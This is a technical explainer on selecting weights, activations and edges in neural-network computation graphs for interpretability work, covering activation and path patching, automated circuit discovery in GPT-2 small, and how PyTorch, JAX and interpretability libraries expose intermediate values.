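# Selecting Weights, Inputs and Intermediate Values in a Neural Network's Computation Graph

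## Computation graphs and what researchers select from them

A neural network is a program that turns one set of numbers into another through a long series of simple operations, mostly multiplications and additions. Training adjusts some of the numbers used in those operations, called weights, until the outputs suit a task. Anyone with a copy of a trained network can read every weight and intermediate result, but the numbers come with no explanation of what they do. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out which parts of a network produce a given behaviour, and how.

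To study part of a network, a researcher first has to specify it in a form a program can use. "The query of head 3 in layer 5" is clear to a colleague, but a program may be unable to use it, because the network's code may have no object with that name and the query's numbers may be stored inside a larger block. Researchers usually make such descriptions exact by treating the network as a graph and describing the parts they want as a subset of it.

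### A graph with ten nodes

A computation graph is a directed graph whose nodes are a network's inputs, its weights and the results of its operations. An edge runs from one node to another where the first value feeds the operation that produces the second. Take a small network with two layers:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x + b_1), \qquad y = W_2h + b_2$$

Here x is the input, W1, b1, W2 and b2 are weights, and ReLU is an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. With one operation to a line, the network looks like this:

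```
x  = input
W1, b1, W2, b2 = weights
m1 = multiply(W1, x)
a1 = add(m1, b1)
h  = relu(a1)
m2 = multiply(W2, h)
y  = add(m2, b2)
```

The graph has ten nodes (one input, four weights and five results) and nine edges. The weights stay the same on every run. The five results are activations, the intermediate values that depend on the input. The graph has no cycles, so a computer can work through the nodes in order.

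The post *Trace* describes a data structure for computation graphs in which every node has a name, an operation and a list of parents, the nodes that provide its inputs. Its example is a full adder, a logic circuit that adds two binary digits and a carry. The example uses the name C for both the incoming and outgoing carry, so in a table that keeps one entry per name, the later C would silently replace the earlier one.

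Researchers draw the graph in different ways. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) treats operations as nodes and activations as the values passed along the edges. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) uses much larger blocks as nodes and notes that finer ones are possible. In the small network above, one could merge m1, a1 and h into a single node called "layer 1". The merged graph would still be correct, but a search of it could not find a1 because a1 would no longer be in the graph.

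### The parts of a transformer

Most language models are transformers. GPT-2 small, released by OpenAI in 2019, is the one interpretability researchers have analyzed most often. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, a width of 768 and a head width of 64 (*Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, 2024). It has about 124.5 million parameters, though many papers give 117 million.

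The model first splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The embedding turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers by looking it up in a table of weights, and GPT-2 adds another vector that encodes the token's position in the text. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, a separate running total for each token position. In each layer, the attention heads read from the residual stream and add their results to it, and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) does the same.

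Attention heads are the only parts that move information between positions. Take head 3 in layer 5, counting both from zero, so that this is the fourth head of the sixth layer. Researchers write it L5H3 or 5.3. At each token position $i$ it receives the residual stream vector $x_i$, after a rescaling step called layer norm, and multiplies it by three weight matrices of 768 by 64. Leaving out some added constants, the results are a query, a key and a value, each 64 numbers long:

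$$q_i = x_iW_Q, \qquad k_i = x_iW_K, \qquad v_i = x_iW_V$$

The head then compares the query at position $i$ with the key at every position $j$ up to and including $i$. Each comparison is a dot product, divided by $\sqrt{64} = 8$. A softmax turns the resulting scores into positive attention weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one. Finally the head mixes the values in those proportions and maps the mixture back to the full width with a fourth matrix:

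$$\text{output}_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,v_j\Big)W_O$$

Queries and keys therefore settle where a head takes information from, and values settle what it takes.

The MLP handles each position separately. It expands the 768 numbers into a larger hidden layer, whose entries researchers call neurons, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back to 768 numbers. After the last layer, the unembedding turns the residual stream into one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. In GPT-2, the unembedding matrix is the embedding matrix transposed, as *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024) points out. Searches for "the unembedding weight" and "the embedding weight" should therefore lead to the same learned numbers.

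### What a query specifies

The word "query" has an unrelated second meaning in this field. Besides the vector inside an attention head, it can mean a search, and that is the sense used from here on unless the words "head's query" or "query vector" appear. A query is a condition that each node of a graph either meets or fails. If $V$ is the set of nodes and $\varphi$ the condition, the selection is

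$$S = \{v \in V : \varphi(v)\}$$

A selection may contain one node, many or none. An empty selection is valid, but it is easy to overlook when a program then tries to change "every selected node" and changes nothing.

A condition can draw on four kinds of information.

| A query may specify | In the two-layer network | In GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| a name | the node called h | the node called L5H3 |
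| a type | every weight: W1, b1, W2, b2 | every attention head: 144 nodes |
| a position in the graph | whatever a1 feeds, directly or through other nodes: h, m2, y | whatever feeds L5H3 directly: the embedding, 60 earlier heads, 5 earlier MLPs |
| a position inside a tensor | the second number in h | the vector at the fourth token in the output of L5H3 |

A tensor is a block of numbers with one or more dimensions. Researchers can select a whole node by its name, type or position in the graph, and a slice of a tensor by its position inside the tensor. They often need to do both. For example, many programs compute all twelve query vectors of a layer as one row of 768 numbers per token, so selecting the query of head 3 means selecting the node and then entries 192 to 255 of each row.

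### One experiment and the selections in it

Some techniques only read a selected value. The logit lens, for instance, applies the unembedding to the residual stream at an intermediate layer to see which tokens that state is closest to. Reading shows what information is present. To learn whether the network uses that information, researchers intervene by changing a value during a run and watching the output. The standard intervention is activation patching, which overwrites an activation in one run with the activation from the same place in a run on a different input.

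Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, give an example from a browser tool they built for people without a research background. The source prompt concerns the Eiffel Tower, and the model completes it with "Paris". The target prompt is "The Colosseum is in the city of", and the model completes it with "Rome". At layer 20, the logit lens shows "France" as the closest token to the state at "Tower", with "Paris" third. The user copies that state into the target run at the same layer, and the model now answers "Paris".

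Behind that one result lie three runs of the model and a series of selections:

1. The node to copy: the residual stream at layer 20, in the run on the source prompt.
2. The slice to copy: the vector at the token "Tower", out of one vector for each token.
3. The node to overwrite: the residual stream at layer 20, in the run on the target prompt.
4. The slice to overwrite: the vector at a chosen token of the target prompt. Its number in the sequence need not match that of "Tower", because models cut words differently. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct uses four tokens for "Colosseum" alone.
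5. The node to read: the logits.
6. The slice to read: the last token position, since the model computes a prediction at every position, and within it the entries for "Paris" and "Rome".

To run the same test on L5H3 in GPT-2 small, a researcher would select the head's output instead of the residual stream and keep the same readout. Researchers usually run many such tests. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise starting with coarse selections, such as the residual stream at a layer and position, then moving to heads or neurons. For a 16-token prompt, testing each of the model's 144 heads at every position takes 144 × 16 = 2,304 patched runs.

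The choice of prompts matters as much as the choice of nodes. Heimersheim and Nanda consider different sources of activations to patch into a run on the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the network that deal with the landmark. Patching in activations from an Italian version of the sentence locates the parts that store which language the sentence is in, and may not affect the parts that recall facts.

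The method also works on networks that do not process text. Cirillo and colleagues patched a transformer that classifies sounds from spectrograms, copying activations from a run on a recording of a vacuum cleaner into a run on a recording of rain. When they patched the MLP of the first block, the score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753 and the model's answer changed. Patching either of the next two MLPs alone also changed the answer.

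What a patch shows depends on how many nodes the researcher selects at once. A node can matter even if patching it alone leaves the output unchanged, so Lincroft and colleagues were too quick to read an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information was elsewhere. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a component C responds only if both A and B carry the right signal. Restoring A's clean-run value in a corrupted run, where the behaviour is missing, changes nothing because B is still wrong. Copying corrupted values into a clean run would show that A, B and C each matter, even when patched one at a time. If C instead needs only one of A and B, restoring either in the corrupted run has an effect, while corrupting just one of them in the clean run has none.

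Real models contain such arrangements. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a task they named indirect object identification (IOI). Three heads, which they called Name Movers, are mainly responsible for copying the right name to the output. When they knocked out all three, other heads took over the copying, and the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one fell by only 5%.

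### From nodes to edges, paths and learned features

Patching a node affects everything downstream of it, so researchers learn little about the path by which the node influences the output. Node A's influence may pass through node B, or it may go directly to the output while B only strengthens or weakens it. Researchers can't distinguish these two cases by patching whole nodes, so they need to select edges instead.

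A circuit, in Wang and colleagues' sense, is a subgraph of the computation graph that is responsible for some behaviour. Hanna and colleagues give a form of this that a program can test. Every node $v$ in a transformer receives the sum of the outputs of the nodes before it. Let $i_e$ be 1 if the edge $e$ from $u$ to $v$ belongs to the circuit and 0 if it does not. Let $z_u$ be the output of $u$ in the current run and $z'_u$ its output in a run on a corrupted prompt. Then the input to $v$ becomes

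$$\sum_{e=(u,v)} \big(i_e\, z_u + (1-i_e)\, z'_u\big)$$

Setting every $i_e$ to 1 gives the ordinary model on the clean prompt, and setting every $i_e$ to 0 gives the model on the corrupted prompt. A circuit is a selection of edges, and it is faithful if the model still shows the behaviour when all edges outside the circuit carry corrupted values.

Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, tests a route from a sender to a receiver. The sender is one head, and the receiver is the query, key or value input of later heads, or the final residual stream. The procedure goes as follows:

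1. Run the model on the original sentence and on one with other names, and save the activations from both.
2. Run it on the original again with every head frozen at its original output, except the sender, which gets its output from the changed sentence. Let the MLPs and layer norms recompute, and save the value that arrives at the receiver.
3. Run the original a last time with only the receiver set to that saved value, and measure the output.

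Freezing blocks every route from A to B that passes through a third head. Routes through MLPs stay open and count as direct, so "the path from A to B" here covers several paths in a graph that has MLPs as nodes.

The team applied path patching backwards from the output, which led them from the Name Movers to four heads that act on the Name Movers' query vectors, and eventually to a circuit of 26 heads. The results also showed why a head's query, key and value inputs should be tested separately. The circuit includes induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and look at what followed it. Heads 4.11 and 2.2 influence the induction heads' keys, but the same test on the induction heads' queries found no significant effect. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) tests the query, key and value channels between every pair of heads in GPT-2. It supports the result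 for 4.11, the stronger of the two, which ranks first among the heads that write into the keys of every induction head.

Researchers use path patching to explore a network and causal scrubbing to test a finished explanation. Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed causal scrubbing in 2022. The researcher states which nodes matter and what information each one carries, then replaces activations with ones from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. If this degrades the behaviour, the explanation was wrong or incomplete. A detailed hypothesis can require treating every path separately. In each of GPT-2 small's twelve layers, a path from the embedding to the output can pass through any one of twelve heads or skip them, and then pass through the MLP or skip it. That gives 26 options per layer and $26^{12}$ paths, or about 95 quadrillion, even without distinguishing token positions.

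All these methods select things that exist in the model as built, whereas attribution graphs add nodes that do not. Researchers add these nodes because single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes a graph of neurons hard to read. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLPs from a large set of features, few of which are active at once. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The researchers then built a graph for a single prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the token embeddings, the output logits and error terms for whatever the features failed to reproduce. The weight of an edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is $a_s w_{s \to t}$, the activation of $s$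 times the strength of its linear connection to $t$.

No query on GPT-2's own graph will return such a feature, because the feature is in the transcoder's weights. Someone has to train the transcoder first, as Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes for GPT-2 small. The graph built with the transcoder also leaves out parts of GPT-2's own graph. Ameisen and colleagues hold attention patterns fixed at the values they had on the prompt, which keeps the connections linear. The edge weights then include the value and output side of L5H3, but the graph omits its query and key. As a result, the graph can show that information moved from one token to another, but not why the head attended there.

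The substitute may not work the way the original does. When the team replaced the MLPs in its 18-layer test model with features from its largest transcoder, without error terms, the resulting model had the same top next token as the original on 50% of a set of prompts. Error terms force the outputs to match on the prompt under study, but the mechanisms may still differ. The team therefore also perturbed features in the original model and found that the effects generally agreed with the graphs, with some deviations.

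### Counting the edges

At the level of heads and MLPs, a graph for GPT-2 small has only 158 nodes (one embedding, 144 heads, 12 MLPs and one output). It has many more edges, because the residual stream carries the output of every node to every later layer.

Consider a head in layer $\ell$. Before it come the embedding, $12\ell$ heads and $\ell$ MLPs, or $1 + 13\ell$ nodes. For L5H3 that is 66. Each of these feeds the head's query, key and value separately, which makes 198 incoming edges for this one head. Over all twelve heads of all twelve layers the total is

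$$\sum_{\ell=0}^{11} 12 \times 3 \times (1+13\ell) = 31{,}320$$

An MLP also receives the outputs of the heads in its own layer, so it has $13(\ell+1)$ incoming edges, and the twelve MLPs have 1,014 in total. The output receives one edge from each of the other 157 nodes. With the 31,320 edges into the heads, the graph has 32,491 edges, the number that Hanna and colleagues give.

Someone who spent ten seconds on each edge would need ninety hours to go through the list once, for one behaviour in a model that is tiny by present standards. Researchers also need software that can act on the parts they select. Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak, for example, worked out a circuit for completing Python documentation in a small model. They could describe it edge by edge but could test it only as a set of heads, because they had no software for editing edges.

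That detail comes from Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, who set out to automate the search. Their algorithm, ACDC, starts from the full graph $G$ and walks from the output back towards the input. At each node it tries removing every incoming edge in turn, by giving that edge its value from a corrupted prompt. If $H$ is the graph so far and $H_{\text{new}}$ the graph without the edge, the edge goes for good when

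$$D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H_{\text{new}}) - D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$$

Here $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the predictions differ from the full model's, and $\tau$ is a threshold the researcher picks.

The ACDC paper reports 32,923 edges for GPT-2 small, 432 more than the count above. The difference is exactly three edges for each of the 144 heads, probably because ACDC represents a head as four connected nodes (query, key, value and output), with edges from the query, key and value to the output. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024), which follows the same convention, describes a head this way. The same rule also gives the ACDC paper's total of 305 edges for a two-layer model with eight heads per layer and no MLPs. That model has 257 edges between its parts and 48 inside its 16 heads.

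Other papers on the same model report very different totals. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) studies extra training that concentrates a behaviour in fewer edges, *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) compares circuits from one prompt to the next, and *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives every token position its own copy of each node. For the totals of 2,041, 10,296 and 32,923, the table lists the conventions that reproduce the published numbers.

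| Source | What counts as an edge | Edges in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| *Circuit Condensation* | as in the count above, but with one shared input for all heads of a layer | 2,041 |
| *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* | only edges into heads, from heads and MLPs of earlier layers, with one input per head | 10,296 |
| *The Communication Map of a Transformer* | only head to head, with query, key and value separate | 28,512 |
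| Hanna and colleagues | the count above | 32,491 |
| Conmy and colleagues | the count above plus three edges inside each head | 32,923 |
| *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* | separate nodes for each token position | about 593,000 on average for one set of IOI prompts |

A statement that a circuit holds "1% of the edges" therefore means little unless the reader knows which edges the full graph contains. Circuit size can also change when the graph and task stay the same. On the IOI task, the circuit in *Circuit Condensation* has 256 edges before the extra training and 58 after it, at the same accuracy.

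For the "greater-than" task, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, Conmy and colleagues report that ACDC kept 68 edges, about 0.2% of the total, and that earlier manual work had found all of them. On IOI, the result depended on the threshold $\tau$. A run with $\tau$ = 0.0575, on a simpler graph that did not split heads into query, key and value, kept nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified. It missed whole classes of heads, including those that push against the right answer. With $\tau$ lowered to 0.00398, ACDC kept 443 of the 32,923 edges (1.3%). The result included two of these opposing heads and a number of heads that the IOI study had not reported.

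It is hard to say whether the extra heads are errors, because the manual circuit is itself uncertain. To score their algorithm, Conmy and colleagues turned the published IOI circuit into a reference list of 1,041 edges. They selected these edges with a query rather than one by one, connecting every head in one group to every head in the next wherever Wang and colleagues had linked the two groups. Hanna and colleagues object to this kind of scoring for another reason. A circuit can share most of its nodes with a reference circuit and still fail to reproduce the model's behaviour, so they test faithfulness directly.

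ACDC's own weakness is cost, since each edge takes at least one run of the model. The simpler IOI search took eight minutes on an A100 graphics processor, while searches that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took hours. Attribution patching replaces the separate runs with an estimate. For an edge from $u$ to $v$ it multiplies the change in the output of $u$ by the gradient of the loss $L$ at the input of $v$:

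$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\,\nabla_v L$$

Gradients can be used to score every edge at once, with two forward passes and one backward pass. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2024) found that this method recovered known circuits better than ACDC on average. Because the gradient is local, it can be near zero at an edge that matters. Hanna and colleagues got more faithful circuits on many tasks by averaging gradients over several blends of the clean and corrupted inputs. On Bau Lab's page *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, David Bau writes that ACDC's lasting value is less in its algorithm than in the idea that circuit discovery can be automated and scored.

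Bhaskar and colleagues used a third method, training a mask over all the edges together. This let them search CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.88 million edges by the same kind of count. They kept about 0.04% of the edges, which still leaves about 1,500 to interpret.

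## Obtaining a graph that contains the component

The edge counts above treat L5H3 as a node. However, most people run GPT-2 with Hugging Face's Transformers library, which computes all twelve heads of a layer together, so L5H3 isn't a separate node in that code. Before writing a query, a researcher therefore needs a graph that contains the value they want. There are five common ways to get one, and they differ mostly in which operations they miss.

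### The module tree

Developers write most open language models in PyTorch, a Python framework. Its basic unit is the module, an object that holds weights and has a `forward` method, which computes the module's outputs from its inputs. Modules can contain other modules, forming a tree, and each module's dotted name is its path in that tree. In Hugging Face's GPT-2, `transformer.h.5.attn` is the attention block of layer 5. It contains two modules, `c_attn`, which computes the queries, keys and values of all twelve heads, and `c_proj`, which multiplies the heads' results by $W_O$.

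The tree exists as soon as the model has loaded, and a program can read every weight from it without running the model. To get activations, the researcher attaches a hook to a module. A hook is a function that PyTorch calls whenever that module runs, and it can read or replace the module's inputs or outputs.

The tree leaves out every operation that the developer wrote as a plain function call. On PyTorch's forum, Samue1, in *Accessing operations in `forward()`*, asked about a model that applies a convolution, then `torch.flatten`, then `torch.sigmoid`. A listing of the model's modules shows only the convolution, because PyTorch doesn't register function calls as modules. The thread *Retrieving forward operations Dynamically* describes the same problem in a program meant to convert PyTorch models to Keras, another framework. The program went through the modules one by one, so it missed a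 sigmoid at the end of the model.

Whether a hook can reach a value depends on how the developer wrote the model. For example, PyTorch offers ReLU both as a module and as a function. The two versions do the same arithmetic, but hooks only work on the module (Taylor and Kriegeskorte, 2023, *Extracting and visualizing hidden activations and computational graphs of PyTorch models*).

A hook can sometimes read a plain function's output as the input to a neighbouring module. In L5H3, a plain function produces the mixture of values, which then goes into `c_proj`, so a hook there can read it as entries 192 to 255 of the input. The head's raw scores, before the softmax, go only into other function calls, so no hook on the unmodified model can reach them.

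The developer's comment under *graphpatch a python library for activation patching* describes a similar case in Llama, Meta's family of language models. ROME, a technique for editing facts stored in a model's weights, needs the result of a multiplication inside the MLP. No module outputs that result, so a hook can read it only as the input to the next step, which happens to be a module. Replacing such a value is harder, because the researcher has to replace it everywhere the model uses it, and each of those places has to be a module too.

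### Hook points

TransformerLens, a library for interpretability research, gets around this by adding modules that do nothing. As TransformerLens' *The Hook System* explains, a hook point is an identity module, one that returns its input unchanged, at a named position in the model. In simplified form, the change to the model's code looks like this:

```
q = x @ W_Q + b_Q                  # no module outputs q
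q = self.hook_q(x @ W_Q + b_Q)     # same numbers, now a module's output
```

The second line computes nothing new, but PyTorch now has a module to which it can attach a hook. One of the documentation's examples happens to switch off L5H3. With shorter names, it reads:

```
def remove_head(z, hook):
    z[:, :, 3, :] = 0
    return z

model.run_with_hooks(prompt, fwd_hooks=[("blocks.5.attn.hook_z", remove_head)])
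```

The tensor at `hook_z` holds each head's mixture of values before $W_O$ is applied. Its four dimensions index the prompt, the token position, the head and the 64 entries in each head's vector, so the function sets head 3 to zero at every token. Backward hooks at the same points receive gradients. `run_with_hooks` removes its hooks after the run, but hooks added by hand stay in place and can alter later experiments.

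This method misses any value without a hook point, and adding hook points takes work. Dumas (2025) notes in *nnterp* that TransformerLens reimplements each architecture from scratch, which can introduce small numerical differences from the original model. This applies to the library's older class, `HookedTransformer`. The current default, `TransformerBridge`, uses names that follow each architecture's own structure.

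### Storing values during a run

In Flax, a neural network library for Google's JAX framework, the developer marks a value for storage with a line in the model's code. The line `self.sow(nnx.Intermediate, 'features', feature)` stores `feature` under the name "features", but only if the researcher runs the model through `nnx.capture`. According to Flax's *Extracting intermediate values*, `capture` gives each module an empty buffer for every type of value the researcher asked for before the run starts. During the run, `sow` writes into the buffer of the matching type. Afterwards, `capture` collects the buffers and removes them.

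If there is no matching buffer, `sow` drops the value without an error. Developers can use this to store only some of the marked values. But someone who asks for the wrong type gets the same empty result as if the model had never computed the value.

The guide's example model runs its `features` method on two inputs, and `capture` returns two vectors of 32 numbers under one name, in the order of the calls. With the option `method_outputs`, `capture` stores the output of every method of every module, and the developer doesn't have to mark anything. The module tree would list both of the example model's layers, `dense1` and `dense2`, but the result contains only `dense1` because no method calls `dense2`.

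Gradients need a trick, because JAX has no stable way to store values from the backward pass. The developer passes the value $x$ through a method called `perturb`, which adds a tensor $p$ of zeros to it. The output doesn't change, and since $p$ enters the computation at the same place as $x$,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial p} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial (x+p)}$$

so the gradient with respect to $p$ is the one the researcher wanted. In the guide's example the model returns three times its input, and the recorded gradient is 3. The rest of the model must use the value that `perturb` returns. If the code carries on with the original $x$, then $p$ has no influence on the output and its gradient is zero.

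Taylor and Kriegeskorte's library TorchLens stores values from PyTorch models without changes to the models' code. It wraps PyTorch's functions, so it records every operation as it runs, whether or not a module is involved. Its sample log of AlexNet, an image classifier, lists 23 modules and 22 operations between input and output. One operation, `flatten_1_15`, belongs to none of the layer modules, so a search of the module tree would not find it. The log of a larger vision model, Swin V2-B, lists 1,932 operations.

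The log also records which operation feeds which, so it is a computation graph in the sense used here. If a model calls the same layer four times, the log numbers the four results to distinguish them. Since version 2.0, TorchLens can also change a stored value and recompute what depends on it. Extracting gradients for all operations is still experimental.

### Compiling the model into operations

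Another approach is to turn the model's code into a graph before the experiment starts. PyTorch's `torch.fx` does this by symbolic tracing. It runs `forward` on a stand-in object that has no numerical values, instead of a real input. Each operation on the stand-in adds a node to the graph and returns a new stand-in.

Such a graph can still omit some of the model's weights. The main example in PyTorch's *torch.fx* is a module with three weight tensors: one called `param`, and the weight and bias of a linear layer. Its code adds the layer's weight to the input, then applies the layer, a ReLU, a sum and a search for the three largest entries. The graph has eight nodes: the input, five operations, the output and the linear layer's weight, which has a node only because the code uses it directly in the addition. The bias has no node of its own because `torch.fx` keeps each of PyTorch's standard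 modules, including the linear layer, as a single node by default. The tensor `param` is missing because the code never uses it. Someone who wants every weight should therefore search the module tree, even when a compiled graph is available.

PyTorch's compiler, `torch.compile`, produces the same kind of graph but works from Python's bytecode, the low-level instructions into which Python translates a program. Its main purpose is speed, but the library graphpatch uses it to access intermediate values. According to graphpatch's *PatchableGraph*, the library builds one graph for the model and one for each module inside it, and nests them in the same way as the original modules.

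graphpatch's *Notes on compilation* has a small example that shows the difference from the module tree. The model has one linear layer, which turns two numbers into three, and uses it twice:

```
return (self.linear(x), self.linear(x + 1))
```

For an example input of three rows with two numbers each, the two records contain the following:

```
Module tree      Compiled graph
model            model
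  linear           x          3 x 2
                   linear_0   input, weight, bias, linear, output
                   add        3 x 2
                   linear_1   input, weight, bias, linear, output
                   output     two tensors, each 3 x 3
```

The module tree lists `linear` once because the model has only one such layer. Each forward pass calls that layer twice, so a hook on it runs twice, and the researcher has to count calls to tell them apart. The addition is not in the tree because the `+` operator is not a module.

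`torch.compile` breaks the same line into steps and assigns each step's result to a variable. The first step applies the layer to `x`, the second computes `add = x + 1`, and the third applies the layer to `add`. graphpatch turns each step into a node, so the addition can be selected as `add`. It also gives each call of the layer its own subgraph, so the second call's result can be selected as `linear_1.output`.

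A researcher can now run tests that would be awkward with hooks. Setting `add` to zero leaves the first output unchanged and reduces every row of the second to the layer's bias. The documentation's example adds one to the first call's output and sets the second call's output to zero in the same run. The graph also has two weight nodes, `linear_0.weight` and `linear_1.weight`, although the model stores only one matrix. A count of weights in a compiled graph can therefore be too high.

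In version 0.1.0, graphpatch named the two calls `linear` and `linear_1`, so scripts written for that version need the new names. It is also hard to tell which operation a name like `add` refers to in a large model, so graphpatch keeps the original source line for every node. Looking up `add` shows the return statement above, with its file and line number. One example in the documentation patches a deeply nested operation, `transformer.h_17.mlp.act.mul_3`, which is a multiplication inside the activation function of the 18th layer.

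All of this requires the compiler to handle the model's code. If compilation fails on a module, graphpatch by default wraps the module without a graph of its internals and gives no warning. Users can then select only the module's inputs, outputs and stored tensors, much as with hooks. The option `error_on_compilation_failure` raises an error instead, which is probably the better choice for anyone who needs a value inside a module. Users can also write the graph for a difficult module by hand. For Hugging Face's models, graphpatch requires turning off the key-value cache, which stores earlier keys and values to speed up text generation.

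A model already compiled for speed is harder to inspect. TorchLens doesn't support such a model, because its forward pass no longer runs as ordinary Python and its operations don't go through the wrapped functions. PyTorch's *Printing and Inspecting Tensors Inside torch.compile* (2026) lists tools for this situation, including one that reports activations and gradients for every module.

### Rewriting the source code

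nnsight began as a more convenient form of module hooks. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, describe a version that wraps every module in an object with an `.input` and an `.output`, and gives access to gradients as well. Researchers write ordinary Python against these values, and nnsight carries out the instructions as the model runs. Values inside a module were out of reach unless they entered or left some smaller module.

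The current version, nnsight 0.8.4, adds a property called `.source`, which lets a researcher select the input and output of each function call inside a module's `forward` method, as if the call were itself a module. nnsight rewrites the method's Python code so that each call passes through a wrapper, then runs the rewritten method in place of the original. Printing `.source` shows the code with the names of the calls.

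In graphpatch's example, this makes the two uses of `linear` separate entries. A rewriter that wraps function calls creates no entry for the addition, because the plus sign is not a call, but the sum is still available as the input of the second call. In GPT-2's attention code, the calls that split the output of `c_attn` into queries, keys and values become selectable.

Rewriting avoids the compiler, so it also works on code that `torch.compile` can't handle. But the selection depends on how the source is written, so a script may stop working if Hugging Face renames a variable or moves a line into another function. Dumas gives this warning about nnterp, a library built on nnsight that uses `.source` to find attention probabilities.

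### Branches that depend on the data

Symbolic tracing fails when a model's input values determine which operations run. PyTorch's documentation gives the example of a function that applies ReLU if the sum of its input is positive and flips the signs otherwise. The stand-in for the input has no numbers to add up, so `torch.fx` can't choose a branch and stops with an error. An `if` that depends only on the model's settings can be traced, because it takes the same branch on every run.

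TorchLens runs the model on a real input and does get a graph, but only of the branch that the model took. An input with a positive sum gives a graph with a ReLU, and one with a negative sum gives a graph with a sign flip. A researcher who searches the second graph for ReLUs finds none, although the model has one. `torch.compile` can handle such code by compiling the parts before and after the decision and leaving the decision to Python. This produces several graphs with a gap between them, called a graph break, and a path search within one graph ends at the gap.

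### What the example input fixes

Some tracers raise no error and instead produce a graph that is right for the example input but wrong for others, so the researcher may not notice that something is missing. PyTorch's *Non-strict Tracing Programming Model* (2025) describes this for `make_fx`, a tracer that PyTorch's compiler uses internally. The example function returns $x^2/6$ if $x$ has more than two entries and $3x$ otherwise. Tracing it with a three-entry input produces a graph that contains only $x^2/6$. For an input of two ones, that graph returns 1/6 for each entry, whereas the original function returns 3.

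Tracers can also turn changeable settings into constants. Dropout, which sets some values to zero at random during training, should be off when researchers study a model. But if the code calls dropout as a function and `torch.fx` traces it in training mode, dropout stays on in the graph even after the switch to evaluation mode. In an example from PyTorch's documentation, 15 values that should pass through unchanged all come out wrong, because dropout at a rate of one half sets each value to zero or doubles it. Using a dropout module avoids the problem, since `torch.fx` leaves the module intact.

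The shapes that graphpatch lists also come from the example input. In "3 x 2" above, the 3 is the number of rows in the example and the 2 is a property of the model. graphpatch can't distinguish the two, so the user has to know which dimensions will change with the next prompt.

### Attention probabilities that no one stores

Some values are missing from every graph of a model because the program never writes them to memory. The most important for interpretability are the attention weights $A_{ij}$, also called attention probabilities. For a text of 1,024 tokens, the longest that GPT-2 accepts, each layer has about 12.6 million of them.

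To avoid storing them, many models use a fused kernel such as FlashAttention. A kernel is a program that runs on a graphics processor, and a fused one carries out several operations in one go. It works through the keys in blocks. For each token position $i$ it keeps only three running quantities over the keys seen so far, where $s_{ij}$ is the score between positions $i$ and $j$:

$$m = \max_j s_{ij}, \qquad \ell = \sum_j e^{s_{ij}-m}, \qquad o = \sum_j e^{s_{ij}-m}\,v_j$$

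If a later block contains a higher score $m'$, the kernel multiplies $\ell$ and $o$ by $e^{m-m'}$. After the last block, $o/\ell$ equals $\sum_j A_{ij}v_j$, the head's weighted sum of values, so the kernel computes this sum without ever storing the full table of probabilities.

Hooks, operation logs and compiled graphs all show such a kernel as a single step that takes in queries, keys and values and outputs the mixture. Researchers can calculate the attention probabilities from the queries and keys, but to change the probabilities they have to load the model with the slower step-by-step version, which Hugging Face calls eager attention.

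In nnterp, the setting `enable_attention_probs=True` gives access to the attention probabilities. Those for layer 5 of GPT-2 are then in `attention_probabilities[5]`, a tensor whose second dimension is the head, so index 3 in that dimension gives L5H3. An example in nnterp's *Advanced Features* removes all attention to the first token and rescales the rest to sum to one. Dumas listed four model classes, including GPT-OSS, for which this access was still unfinished in November 2025.

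### What each method reaches

Comparisons of these tools go out of date quickly. For example, graphpatch's overview still describes TorchLens as unable to patch activations and nnsight as limited to module inputs and outputs, but neither is true any more. The table follows the descriptions above.

| Method | Weights | Module outputs | Operations inside a module | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
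| PyTorch module tree with hooks | all, without a run | yes | no, unless the value enters or leaves a smaller module | of weights and of module inputs and outputs |
| TransformerLens hook points | all | where there is a hook point | where there is a hook point | at hook points |
| Flax `sow` and `capture` | all, from the model object | yes, with `method_outputs` | where the developer added `sow` | where the developer added `perturb` |
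| TorchLens | those that the run used | yes | yes, on the branch taken | experimental |
| `torch.fx` | as nodes only where the code uses them directly | yes | yes, except inside standard PyTorch modules | not in the graph, but the traced model supports them |
| graphpatch | as nodes, once for each call | yes | yes, where compilation succeeds | not in the graph, but the patched model supports them |
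| nnsight | all, from the wrapped model | yes | function calls, through `.source` | yes |

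## Selecting by name

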